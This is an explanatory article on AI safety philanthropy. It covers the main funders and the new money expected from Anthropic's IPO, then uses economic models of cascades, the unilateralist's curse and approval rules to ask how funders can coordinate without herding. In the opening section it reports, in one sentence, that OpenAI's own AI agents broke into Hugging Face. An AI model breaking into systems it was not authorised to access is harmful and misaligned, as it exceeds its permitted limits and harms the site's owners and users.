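# How many AI safety funders can coordinate without herding

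## Who funds AI safety, and why coordination is now a question

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether the systems act against their makers' intentions or people misuse them. Technical researchers study how models reach their answers, test them for dangerous abilities, and design ways to monitor or restrain them. Others do policy work on laws, standards and treaties. Very little of this work has paying customers, and outside the AI companies most of the field depends on grants.

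AI safety grants vary widely in size and in what they pay for. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund started in 2017, gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, granted $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Grants also pay for university research, training courses and policy groups.

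### The established funders

Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026), but that total also covers global health, animal welfare and other causes. Its staff usually look for AI safety projects themselves instead of waiting for applications.

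The other long-standing donor is Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has organised grant rounds since 2019. There are also several smaller or newer grantmakers.

| Funder | What it is | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Tuna and Moskovitz, now seeking other donors | $400m | $1bn |
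| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds, mostly with Tallinn's money | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| Manifund | Open platform for small, fast grants | $6m | $6m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | none | $250m |
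| Lightcone Commons | New joint fund backed by Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | none | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that began making grants in 2026 | none | $4m |

The 2025 column adds up to about $540 million, and Coefficient accounts for roughly three-quarters of it. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.8 billion, and Coefficient's share falls to 56%. Its share falls because, although it expects to more than double its giving, the others expect to grow faster. The Long-Term Future Fund and one other small fund publish too little to fill in both columns, but including rough guesses for them would move either share by only a point or two.

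These shares are approximate. Coefficient's $400 million includes only published grants from two of its funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. A small amount of money is counted twice because some of these funders give to one another. The 2026 figures are even less certain. Longview's is double its total for the first half of the year, and the OpenAI Foundation's is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion across all causes will go to AI safety.

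Both columns also count only philanthropic grants. Governments pay for some AI safety work. Britain's AI Security Institute, for instance, does its own research and funds other people's. AI companies also employ many of the field's researchers directly. Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety must therefore be well below its share of grants. But its share of grants is what matters to researchers who work outside governments and AI companies.

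### The new money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, before the banks exercised an option to buy more, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The offering valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and made many people interested in AI safety potential large donors.

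The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its much lower estimate on the last private share price. The estimates differ because the share price rose, not because the founders pledged more. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator calls the pledges voluntary and revocable. The founders have yet to settle the timing, amounts or recipients, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026).

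Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also announced the company's own fund, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of its shares. By late October the company had put in 846.8 million shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compared the announcement with the filing. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price settles 50% above the previous milestone. This is the firmest of the promises because Anthropic has already transferred the shares, though to a subsidiary it wholly owns. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides who gets the money.

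The third source is Anthropic's employees, who number about 5,300. Roughly half take part in a scheme in which the company matches their gifts of shares with more shares. The match was three to one for early hires, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). Token Runner found that the scheme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Anthropic estimates that the founders' pledges, the matching scheme and the new fund together dedicate about 20% of its shares to the public good, but it gives no breakdown.

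The OpenAI Foundation is another source of new money besides Anthropic. It holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson put at about $130 billion. The Foundation is a single institution with one board, so it adds one large funder, whereas Anthropic's staff could add hundreds or thousands of small and medium-sized ones.

### From pledges to grants

Pledged shares become available money only once their owners are free to hand them over. Most Anthropic insiders have signed lock-up agreements that bar them from selling for a period after the company goes public. AsiaOne reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

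The lock-up ends in stages. From the first day of trading, staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could together sell up to 316 million shares, capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch listed later releases of 303 million shares on December 15 and again on January 5, then 353 million on January 19 and again on February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow once the company has reported its 2026 results, with further batches over the rest of the year. These figures are limits on what all holders may sell for any purpose, and most of the stock may never go to charity.

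Many new donors will use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose the recipients later. US law sets no deadline for paying the money out, so a completed gift can stay in the account indefinitely.

In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, published in July 2026, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who has long criticised big philanthropy, argued about how fast the money will be spent. Berger estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic donors together have perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets. Spending 10% of that a year, which he thought "not a crazy assumption", would come to $40 billion, roughly five times what the Gates Foundation spends. He stressed how uncertain both numbers were, since they depend on the share prices of two volatile companies.

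Reich pointed out that the wealthy have historically given away about 1% or 1.5% a year. On the same $400 billion, that comes to between $4 billion and $6 billion. Reich also made a case for the higher figure, because donors who believe that AI will transform the world within a decade have a strong reason to spend before it does. The plausible range still spans a factor of ten, and it is also unclear which causes the money will go to.

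The evidence on that last point is thin, and some of it should temper hopes in AI safety. Anthropic explained in its announcement that it keeps its AI safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value, and that the fund is for other things, such as helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Charities working on global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking donations from the same employees. Berger, however, expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety in particular.

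If 5% of the new giving went to AI safety, to use a made-up share, the field would gain $2 billion a year from $40 billion in new giving. That is more than every funder in the table expects to give in 2026. If new giving were $4 billion a year, the field would gain $200 million, half of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Either way, AI safety would have many more donors than it has had.

### Why coordination is now a question

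When one funder supplied three-quarters of the grants, the field needed little deliberate coordination. Coefficient's staff knew where most of the money was going because they were granting it, and they were unlikely to fund the same project twice by accident. But the field depended on their judgment. If they underrated a line of research, the people working on it had few other funders to ask.

More donors should help with that, but whether they do depends on how they decide what to fund, and most of the new ones will be short of time. In Reich's experience, rich donors in Silicon Valley want to be effective, to spend their money within their lifetimes and to avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Reich suggests giving the money to an organisation that makes grants on behalf of many donors, such as Coefficient. In the same Asterisk conversation, Berger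 expected "well under 50 percent" deference to existing organisations like Coefficient, partly because the OpenAI Foundation will make its own decisions.

Berger was talking about philanthropy as a whole, but the tendency to rely on a few assessors is probably stronger in AI safety, because it has so few of them. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants. Longview has 13, and no other funder in the table has more than eight. Coefficient therefore has around two-thirds of the staff even as its share of the money falls towards half, so money is spreading out faster than the capacity to assess grants.

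Suppose three neighbours each need a new roof. If they share the cost of scaffolding, or each get a quote from a different roofer and compare the figures, they are coordinating, and all of them gain. If the second neighbour meets the first one's roofer, has doubts, and hires him anyway because the first neighbour did, the second neighbour is herding. The third neighbour then sees the same van outside two houses and counts two recommendations, when there was only one. The neighbours' judgments can also be correlated without any copying. If they never speak but each picks the top-rated roofer on the same website, and the ratings are fake, all three end up with leaking roofs.

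*Coordination* means that funders adjust their grants to one another by sharing money, information, costs or decisions. *Herding* means that they copy one another's choices or verdicts instead of using their own evidence. *Correlated judgments* are assessments that tend to be wrong about the same projects, whether or not anyone copied. Copying is one cause of correlated judgments, and economists have models of how even careful people come to copy others. Shared advisers and similar training are other causes, and a common stake in the share price of AI companies may be another.

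A single expert funder avoids duplication but has no other funder to catch its mistakes. Several funders can catch one another's mistakes, but only to the extent that they judge separately. Some of the most convenient ways of coordinating, such as sharing a shortlist or all reading one investigator's report, lead them to judge alike. Even fifty donors will form nearly the same opinion if they all rely on the same report.

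A good deal therefore depends on what exactly the funders share. The main arrangements, ordered that way, are these:

- Money: pooled funds, into which several donors pay and from which one body makes the grants.
- Decisions: joint grant rounds, in which several evaluators assess the same applications and a fixed procedure turns their assessments into grants.
- Costs: shared due diligence, where one organisation checks an applicant's identity, legal status, finances and conduct on behalf of many funders.
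- Facts: common application forms, and open records of who has applied and who has already paid.
- Opinions: published evaluations, donor forums, advisers, and lead funders whom others follow.
- Very little: separate budgets, which individual grantmakers spend on their own judgment.

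## What goes wrong when funders do not coordinate

Funders who do not coordinate can leave a good project without money because each leaves it to somebody else. They can also fund a bad project, since only one of them has to like it. Both funders and applicants end up repeating a lot of work.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Investors want to fund a promising start-up early, when their money buys the most equity. Donors get no equity, and in nonprofit funding "everyone wants to be last", according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, because donors can spend their money on something else if others fund their favourite charity first.

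GiveWell, a charity evaluator that advised Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, described the problem in *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014). Alice and Bob like the same charity, and either would fill its whole funding gap alone. If one learns that the other will give, their best choice is to give nothing, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give first.

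Suppose Alice and Bob each have $1 million to give, and their shared favourite charity needs $1 million. Filling that gap is worth 10 points to each of them. Each also has a second-choice charity, where $1 million is worth 6 points to that donor and nothing to the other. A donor who waits ends up giving to their second choice. The table lists Alice's points first.

| | Bob pays | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
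| Alice pays | 10, 10 | 10, 16 |
| Alice waits | 16, 10 | 6, 6 |

If Bob waits, Alice does better by paying, since 10 is more than 6. If Bob pays, she does better by waiting, since 16 is more than 10. Bob faces the same choice, so each wants the charity funded but would rather the other paid. If they cannot talk and both follow the same strategy, the only stable one is to pay 40% of the time. Both then wait 36% of the time, and the charity they both like best gets nothing. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* describes this outcome, in which both donors fund their second choices instead. Both pay 16% of the time, which gives the charity a million dollars more than it can use.

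If they do talk, each can give $500,000 to the favourite and $500,000 to a second choice, and each gets 13 points. GiveWell recommended this even split.

Splitting gets harder when one donor responds to what another has given. Suppose Bob has promised to fill a charity's remaining funding gap. Alice gives the charity $1 million, so Bob gives it $1 million less and sends that money to his second choice. The charity is no better off, and Alice has in effect paid for something she does not care about. Grantmakers call it *funging*, from "fungible", when one funder's grant displaces another's and the recipient gains less than the sum given.

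In 2014, a donor privately told GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to SCI, a deworming charity. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell had fully adjusted for the gift, it would have steered $1 million of other money elsewhere, leaving SCI with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the giving season, SCI would have ended up with $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, so disclosing the plan halved the gift's effect on SCI's total instead of eliminating it.

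A year later, *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (GiveWell, 2015) compared three policies for how much of the funding gaps at GiveWell's top charities Good Ventures should fill. Good Ventures could wait until individuals had given and then fill the rest, which would make their gifts pointless. It could match their gifts dollar for dollar, which would encourage them to give but let them decide where its money went. Or it could commit to a fixed share regardless of what they gave. GiveWell chose a fixed share that covered all of the most urgent gaps and about half of a wider set of good ones, roughly $44.4 million in total.

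Even a fixed share leaves some funging, because gaps carry over from year to year. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed this out. If an individual gives an extra $1 million now, next year's gap may be $1 million smaller, and a big donor who covers half of it would then give $500,000 less. Hoffman objected in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that the policy treated other donors as adversaries before they had done anything wrong, and that a donor as large as Good Ventures probably owed more than half. GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the approach in 2016, and Good Ventures began setting a budget that did not depend on the size of the gaps.

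Funging also comes up in AI safety. A grant to an organisation that Good Ventures would have funded anyway mostly leaves Good Ventures with more money to spend. An evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that Good Ventures is often happy for other donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects it cannot fund. The evaluator thought others in the round gave this too little attention.

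The two-donor game probably exaggerates how much small donors hold back. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2016) wrote up, the economist S. Nageeb Ali noted that many people get a "warm glow" from contributing personally, which they lose if someone else pays. The gain from waiting also shrinks as donors' tastes converge. If Alice valued Bob's second choice as much as he did, she would not mind which of them paid for the favourite. But donors who agree that closely may share blind spots.

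A conditional pledge can also make waiting less attractive. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first Lightcone Commons round if other funders also put in $10 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Funders who held back, hoping he would pay, risked the round losing his money as well as theirs.

### Repeated applications and duplicated checks

When one funder turns a project down, the applicant usually goes to another and fills in a new form with many of the same questions. Lightcone Commons, which is promoting an alternative, says that applicants often approach dozens of funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* makes a similar complaint. Its solution is a public database of AI safety projects, with a single profile that applicants can send to every funder.

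The time this wastes is hard to estimate. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants* cites an Australian study in which researchers spent an average of 34 working days on each proposal, and an American one in which the lead researcher alone spent 116 hours. Its point, though, was that philanthropic applications take far less work. BlueDot Impact's form for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's form is much longer. One critic called it exceptionally long and annoying, although a commenter used to US government health grants found it easy.

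Even short applications take a lot of time in total, and most of that time goes to applications that fail. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai's first round drew 581 applications for 33 grants, which averaged about $30,000. If each application took half a day, applicants spent about 290 working days competing for about $1 million.

Evaluators also run short of time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asked its evaluators to skim about 200 proposals and form opinions on at least 50, and told them to expect 30 hours of work. That allows at most 36 minutes for each of the 50, even if they skim none of the others. The evaluator who criticised the round read no application in full. The fund's staff replied that a shorter form would bring in more low-effort applications, which would also take up evaluators' time.

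Some of the repetition is useful, though. If five funders each look up a charity's legal registration, four of them have wasted their time. But if all five separately judge whether its research plan makes sense, they have five pieces of evidence, and a good project that one of them misjudges gets another chance. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) weighs these extra chances against the cost of evaluating the same project more than once. Funders can therefore share factual checks at little risk, but when they share a verdict on the work, they lose some of the independent evidence and extra chances.

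### Gaps that everyone thinks someone else covers

Suppose three funders each think there is an 80% chance that one of the other two will pay for small policy projects, so all three stay out. Nobody pays, which means the true chance was zero. Unlike Alice and Bob, none of these funders is holding out for a better deal, and any of them would pay if it knew the others would not.

Funders often have no way to know what other funders are giving. Coefficient announced a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026, but Manifund could not find it in Coefficient's public database. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but had not published a list by November 1. Announced money may also never arrive. The Navigation Fund, Jed McCaleb's foundation, once said it was giving $20 million a year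 to AI safety, but its website no longer mentions this. Manifund found that the money seems never to have materialised, in which case any funder that relied on it would have left a gap.

Small grants seem the most likely to be neglected. The OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work, Longview had no open calls in November, and Macroscopic does not answer most proposals. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years an obvious place for individuals to apply, gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The announcement *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* also says that existing funders give smaller grants the least attention. But funders may have stayed away because small grants take a lot of staff time for the money they move, not because they misjudged what other funders would do.

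Other funders are now filling part of this gap. By November 1, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, nearly all of them in 2026. In September, Coefficient gave up its programme for people moving into AI safety careers. It passed the work to BlueDot, with a grant to support it, and told applicants where to go. This took very little coordination, but if Coefficient had closed the programme quietly, other funders might have kept assuming it was there.

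### One mistaken backer is enough

When there are many separate funders, a project that one rejects can still get money from another, which helps bad projects as well as good ones that were misjudged. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why this matters when a project can do harm. The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each go ahead alone. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group acts too often, even if its average estimate is right.

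In their model, each funder sees the project's true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result looks positive. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, so that the project does harm, a single funder wrongly approves it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N funders approves it is 1 − 0.84^N, or about 50% for four funders and 82% for ten. This can happen even if no funder is selfish or biased. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, and it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought that a few "could do little harm".

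The reverse happens when every funder has a veto. The funder with the lowest estimate of a project's value then decides, and the group turns down too many good projects.

For AI safety, this means hundreds of new donors could make some harmful projects more likely to get funded, even if the newcomers are as careful as the old funders. Such a project might publish a safety technique that also makes AI systems more dangerous, or run a campaign that turns politicians against regulation.

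### How many approvals a project should need

The curse depends on how many funders must approve a grant. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two evaluators working in parallel, where either can approve a project, with two in series, where both must. The parallel setup accepts more bad projects, while the serial one rejects more good ones.

Suppose five funders judge independently, and each backs a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. All five miss a good project with probability 0.3^5, or 0.24%, so if one backer is enough, 99.8% of good projects get funded. If a majority is required, 84% do, which is the sum of the chances of exactly three approvals (30.9%), four (36.0%) and five (16.8%). The last column of the table assumes that half of all projects are good.

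| Approvals required | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance that a project with exactly this many approvals is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% | 7% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% | 30% |
| 3 (majority) | 84% | 16% | 70% |
| 4 | 53% | 3% | 93% |
| 5 (unanimity) | 17% | 0.2% | 99% |

A project that one funder likes and four reject has only a 7% chance of being good. It therefore makes sense to let one backer be enough only if a good project gains about 13 times as much as a bad one loses. Sah and Stiglitz use the same kind of test, accepting projects on which the evaluators split only if those projects are worth having on average.

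*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, a later paper by Sah and Stiglitz (1988), proved that majority rule is best when evaluators are as likely to reject a good project as to approve a bad one, as these five are, and a project picked at random is worth nothing on average. If bad projects are more common or more costly, the funders should require more of them to agree. Suppose only 20 of 100 applicants are good. If one backer is enough, the funders pay for all 20 good projects and 67 bad ones. By majority they pay for 17 good and 13 bad, and by unanimity for 3 good and almost no bad ones.

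For much AI safety research, one backer should still be enough. If a $100,000 study finds nothing, the loss is about $100,000 and some people's time, while a success can be worth many times that and can teach other funders something. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says in *Our grantmaking process* that its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of technical communication outside academic papers. A majority vote would probably have stopped that grant.

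A project that could do damage well beyond the cost of the grant should need more approvals. If a bad project does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, even four approvals out of five are too few. The number required should depend mainly on how much harm the project could do, so a cheap project can need more approvals than an expensive one.

All of this assumes that the funders judge independently. If all five reach the same judgments, perhaps because they rely on the same report, they approve or reject each project together, so it makes no difference whether the rule requires one approval, three or five. Every rule then passes 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, as a single funder would. Under majority rule, both figures are worse than with independent judgments. When one approval is enough, the field loses many more good projects, but the share of bad ones that pass falls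 from 83% to 30%. Copying therefore weakens the unilateralist's curse, but only by reducing five opinions to one.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share and discuss their evidence, lower their own estimates, or follow a group procedure such as a vote.

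Funders can mark down their estimates of a project's value without contacting each other. Each funder asks what the project would be worth if every other funder had rejected it, because its decision matters only in that case. Careful bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid below their estimate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* identifies a problem with this reasoning. If the others have all said no, they probably know something the funder doesn't, so the funder should say no too. But if everyone reasons like that, the others' rejections carry no information, and the funder should trust its own judgment.

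Each funder can limit the problem by backing only some of the projects it likes. With equal stakes and half of all projects good, the post's formula has each of the five funders above back about 42% of the projects it likes. Then 82% of good projects and 49% of bad ones get money. A simple majority vote funds more of the good projects and fewer of the bad ones, so the funders gain a lot by comparing verdicts.

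They can do that without giving up their own opinions. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for a vote is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a funder obeys the result but keeps its own opinion. For this to work, each funder has to record its verdict before seeing the others'. Five separate verdicts followed by a majority vote give 84% and 16%. If four funders adopt the first one's verdict and then vote, the figures return to 70% and 30%, although the funders appear to agree unanimously. Economists call one form of this copying an information cascade.

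A vote also stops mavericks who turn out to be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record supports acting alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to the same documents would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that a little recklessness helped. AI safety funding has so few assessors that too much agreement seems the likelier fault for ordinary research, which is another reason to save group decisions for projects that could do real harm.

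The Survival and Flourishing Fund tried something close to this in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs its rounds, can refuse to facilitate a grant if it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, to get help with cases where people disagreed about the possible harm. The company at first mistakenly told the fund's evaluators that the panel could veto grants, but the opinions were not binding. If each of the nine organisations had held an independent veto, with the same 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, only 4% of good projects would have survived.

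The company chose organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding, and it especially wanted ones active in the same areas as the applicants. These organisations know the work, but they may also be competing for the same money. The company does not show evaluators each organisation's answer, but it typically tells them how many were for and against. An evaluator who sees that count before reaching a verdict may follow it.

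## How shared assessments make many funders err together

Careful, well-meaning funders can all make the same mistake. They may copy one another because each assumes the others know something it doesn't, or their staff may copy colleagues to protect their own reputations. Funders who copy nobody can still make the same mistake if they all rely on one source.

### Copying because others may know more

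*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how sensible people can make the same mistake by copying one another. In an *information cascade*, each person sees what others chose earlier and rationally ignores their own evidence.

Suppose several funders consider the same project, one after another. Half of all projects are good, and a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, so each funder says yes if the project is more likely to be good than bad. Each does some research, which correctly indicates whether the project is good 70% of the time. Each also sees the earlier funders' decisions, but not their research. If the evidence is exactly balanced, the funder tosses a coin.

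- Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so everyone can tell from her decision what she found.
- Ben goes second. If his evidence agrees with Ann's, he makes the same decision. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
- Cara sees that Ann and Ben both said yes, but her own evidence is negative. It cancels Ann's, which leaves Ben's yes. Ben says yes to 85% of good projects (the 70% where his evidence is positive, plus half of the other 30%) and to 65% of bad ones. The project therefore has a 57% chance of being good, which is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), and Cara says yes.
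- Dev knows that Cara would have said yes whatever she had found, so her decision tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was and also says yes, as does everyone after him.

If Ann and Ben make different decisions, the two cancel out and Cara is in the same position Ann was. But the first two funders start a cascade 79% of the time, and the chance that one has started by the sixth funder is 99%.

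If each funder's evidence is right with probability p, a long sequence of funders settles on the right answer with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). For p = 0.7, that is 1.19 / 1.58, or about 75%. The table compares this with other arrangements of the same funders.

| Arrangement | Chance of the right answer |
|---|---|
| One funder alone | 70% |
| A long sequence, with coin tosses for ties | 75% |
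| Three funders who judge separately and vote | 78% |
| A long sequence in which funders follow their own evidence when tied | 84% |
| Eleven funders who judge separately and vote | 92% |

A hundred funders deciding in sequence can therefore do worse than three who judge separately. An outsider who sees a hundred approvals should be only 75% confident in the project, because the last 98 funders would have approved it whatever their own evidence showed. Small differences in how funders decide also change the model's results. If Ben follows his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, Cara learns more from his decision, and the funders do noticeably better.

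Banerjee (1992) gave a starker example in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, and general opinion very slightly favours restaurant A. Ninety-nine of them have private information that B is better, but the one person who has heard good things about A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first's, so they follow general opinion and also pick A. Everyone else does the same, and all hundred eat at the restaurant that is almost certainly worse. Each person chose sensibly, but by copying they hid their own information from those who chose later. Banerjee calls this harm to others a "herd externality".

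Rejections can spread in the same way. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a journal referee who learns that another journal has turned a paper down, and so leans towards rejecting it. Only one journal can publish a paper, so it can collect many rejections but only one acceptance. Small grants work similarly, because an applicant who gets the money usually stops looking. In the example above, a good project fails if Ann and Ben both turn it down, which happens 19.5% of the time. The five independent funders in the previous section all missed a good project only 0.24% of the time. But copying also stops more bad projects, with about 40% of them getting money, compared with 83% when five funders judge independently.

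### What starts a cascade and what breaks it

Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a slightly more accurate first funder can make the whole group less accurate. Suppose Ann decides first, Ben decides second, and everyone after Ann would be right 70% of the time using only their own evidence. If Ann is right 71% of the time, Ben should follow her even against his own evidence, and so should everyone after him, so the whole group is right 71% of the time. If Ann is right only 69% of the time, Ben trusts his own evidence, later funders learn from both of them, and a long sequence of funders is right about 80% of the time. Having the most expert funder announce its decision last can therefore help. In practice, the most expert funder often decides first because it has the least to gain from waiting.

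Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices, then show those choices to everyone else. The first few people decide with less information, but later people get much more. A group of funders could do the same by asking the first five to record their verdicts privately, then publishing all five together.

Cascades are also fragile. However many funders have joined one, it rests on about two people's evidence, so a modest piece of public news can overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for people whose evidence is right 75% of the time. Without public news, 1,000 people deciding in sequence end up in the right cascade 81% of the time. With about ten independent pieces of news along the way, that rises to 98%. Publishing grant results, including failures, should therefore help funders correct shared mistakes. But weak news released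 before anyone has decided can do harm, because it may sway the first funders and hide their own findings from later ones.

### Cascades in the laboratory

The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the model in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used one urn with two light balls and one dark ball, and another with two dark balls and one light. In each round they chose an urn at random and kept the choice secret. Six students took turns to draw a ball from it, look at the ball privately, put it back and announce to the group which urn they thought it was. A correct guess paid $2.

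Each draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time, close to the 70% in the funders' example. If the first two students both announced the light urn, a third who drew a dark ball had a better chance of being right by announcing the light urn too. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds where they were possible (73%), and some settled on the wrong urn.

These students had no reputation to protect and no reason to please one another, so the experiment shows that wanting to be right is enough to make people copy. But they did not always copy when they should have according to the model, and anyone who sticks to their own evidence gives later people something to learn from. Unlike the students, funders don't know how accurate the others are, so they may trust a famous funder too much or an unknown one too little.

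### Sharing evidence and sharing verdicts

Cascades happen because people see what others decided but not why. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with a group whose members can see one another's evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben found positive evidence about a project, and the next nine funders all found negative evidence. If they share only their decisions, all eleven say yes. If they share their evidence, Cara, the third funder, still says yes, because the evidence is two to one in favour. Dev's evidence makes it two to two. The fifth funder's evidence makes it three to two against, so that funder and everyone after says no.

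Seeing other funders' evidence can improve a funder's judgment, but seeing only their verdicts can lead it to adopt those verdicts instead of forming its own. Suppose one funder reports that it interviewed a team's last two employers and both had doubts. Another funder can weigh that against its own findings. If the first funder reports only that it declined to fund the team, the second has a reason to decline too, but no evidence to weigh.

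Sharing evidence also makes funders agree. If eleven funders pool everything they know before anyone decides, they will all make the same choice, and they will be right 92% of the time because that choice rests on eleven separate pieces of research. Their accuracy depends on how much independent research goes into the pool, and a funder that can read everyone else's research may stop doing its own.

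A verdict can convey some of the evidence behind it. Banerjee points out that a choice reveals more when people can vary its size. A yes could mean anything from mild interest to near certainty, but an estimate that a project has a 65% chance of success tells other funders a good deal about what the funder found. If estimates are precise enough, others can infer the evidence from them, and the herd externality disappears. A funder who cannot share a confidential reference can therefore still publish its estimate of the project's chances.

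Some factual records also convey verdicts. A public list of a project's funders helps others avoid funding the same work twice, but it also shows who liked the project. Survival and Flourishing Corp's count of advisers for and against a grant likewise gives their verdicts without their reasons.

### Copying to protect a reputation

Many people who recommend grants are spending someone else's money and want to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers in this position may copy one another and ignore what they know, even though this hurts investors as a whole.

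Suppose half of all grant officers are skilled, but nobody, including the officers, knows which ones. A skilled officer's evidence is right 90% of the time and an unskilled officer's is right 50% of the time, so the average is again 70%. The donor sees what each officer recommends and later learns whether the project was good. One correct recommendation raises the chance that an officer is skilled from 50% to 64%, while one wrong recommendation lowers it from 50% to 17%.

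Another project looks 60% likely to be good before anyone investigates. Ann recommends it. Ben's evidence is negative, which cancels Ann's and leaves the chance at 60%. If Ben recommends the project, he can expect the donor to think him 45% likely to be skilled (0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 17%). If he advises against it, he can expect only 36%, so he recommends it.

That may be bad for the donor. If a bad project loses twice as much as a good one gains, a project with a 60% chance of success loses value on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2). Ben would turn it down if the money were his own, but his incentive is to be right as often as possible, however much is lost when he is wrong.

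Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required skilled people to make some of the same mistakes. In that case, disagreeing with a colleague suggests that at least one of the two is unskilled, which is a further reason to agree. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), commenting on the paper, showed that this assumption is generally unnecessary. In the example above, the officers' errors are independent and Ben copies anyway. The assumption matters only if the project starts out exactly 50% likely to be good, because Ben is then otherwise indifferent and the fear of disagreeing determines his choice.

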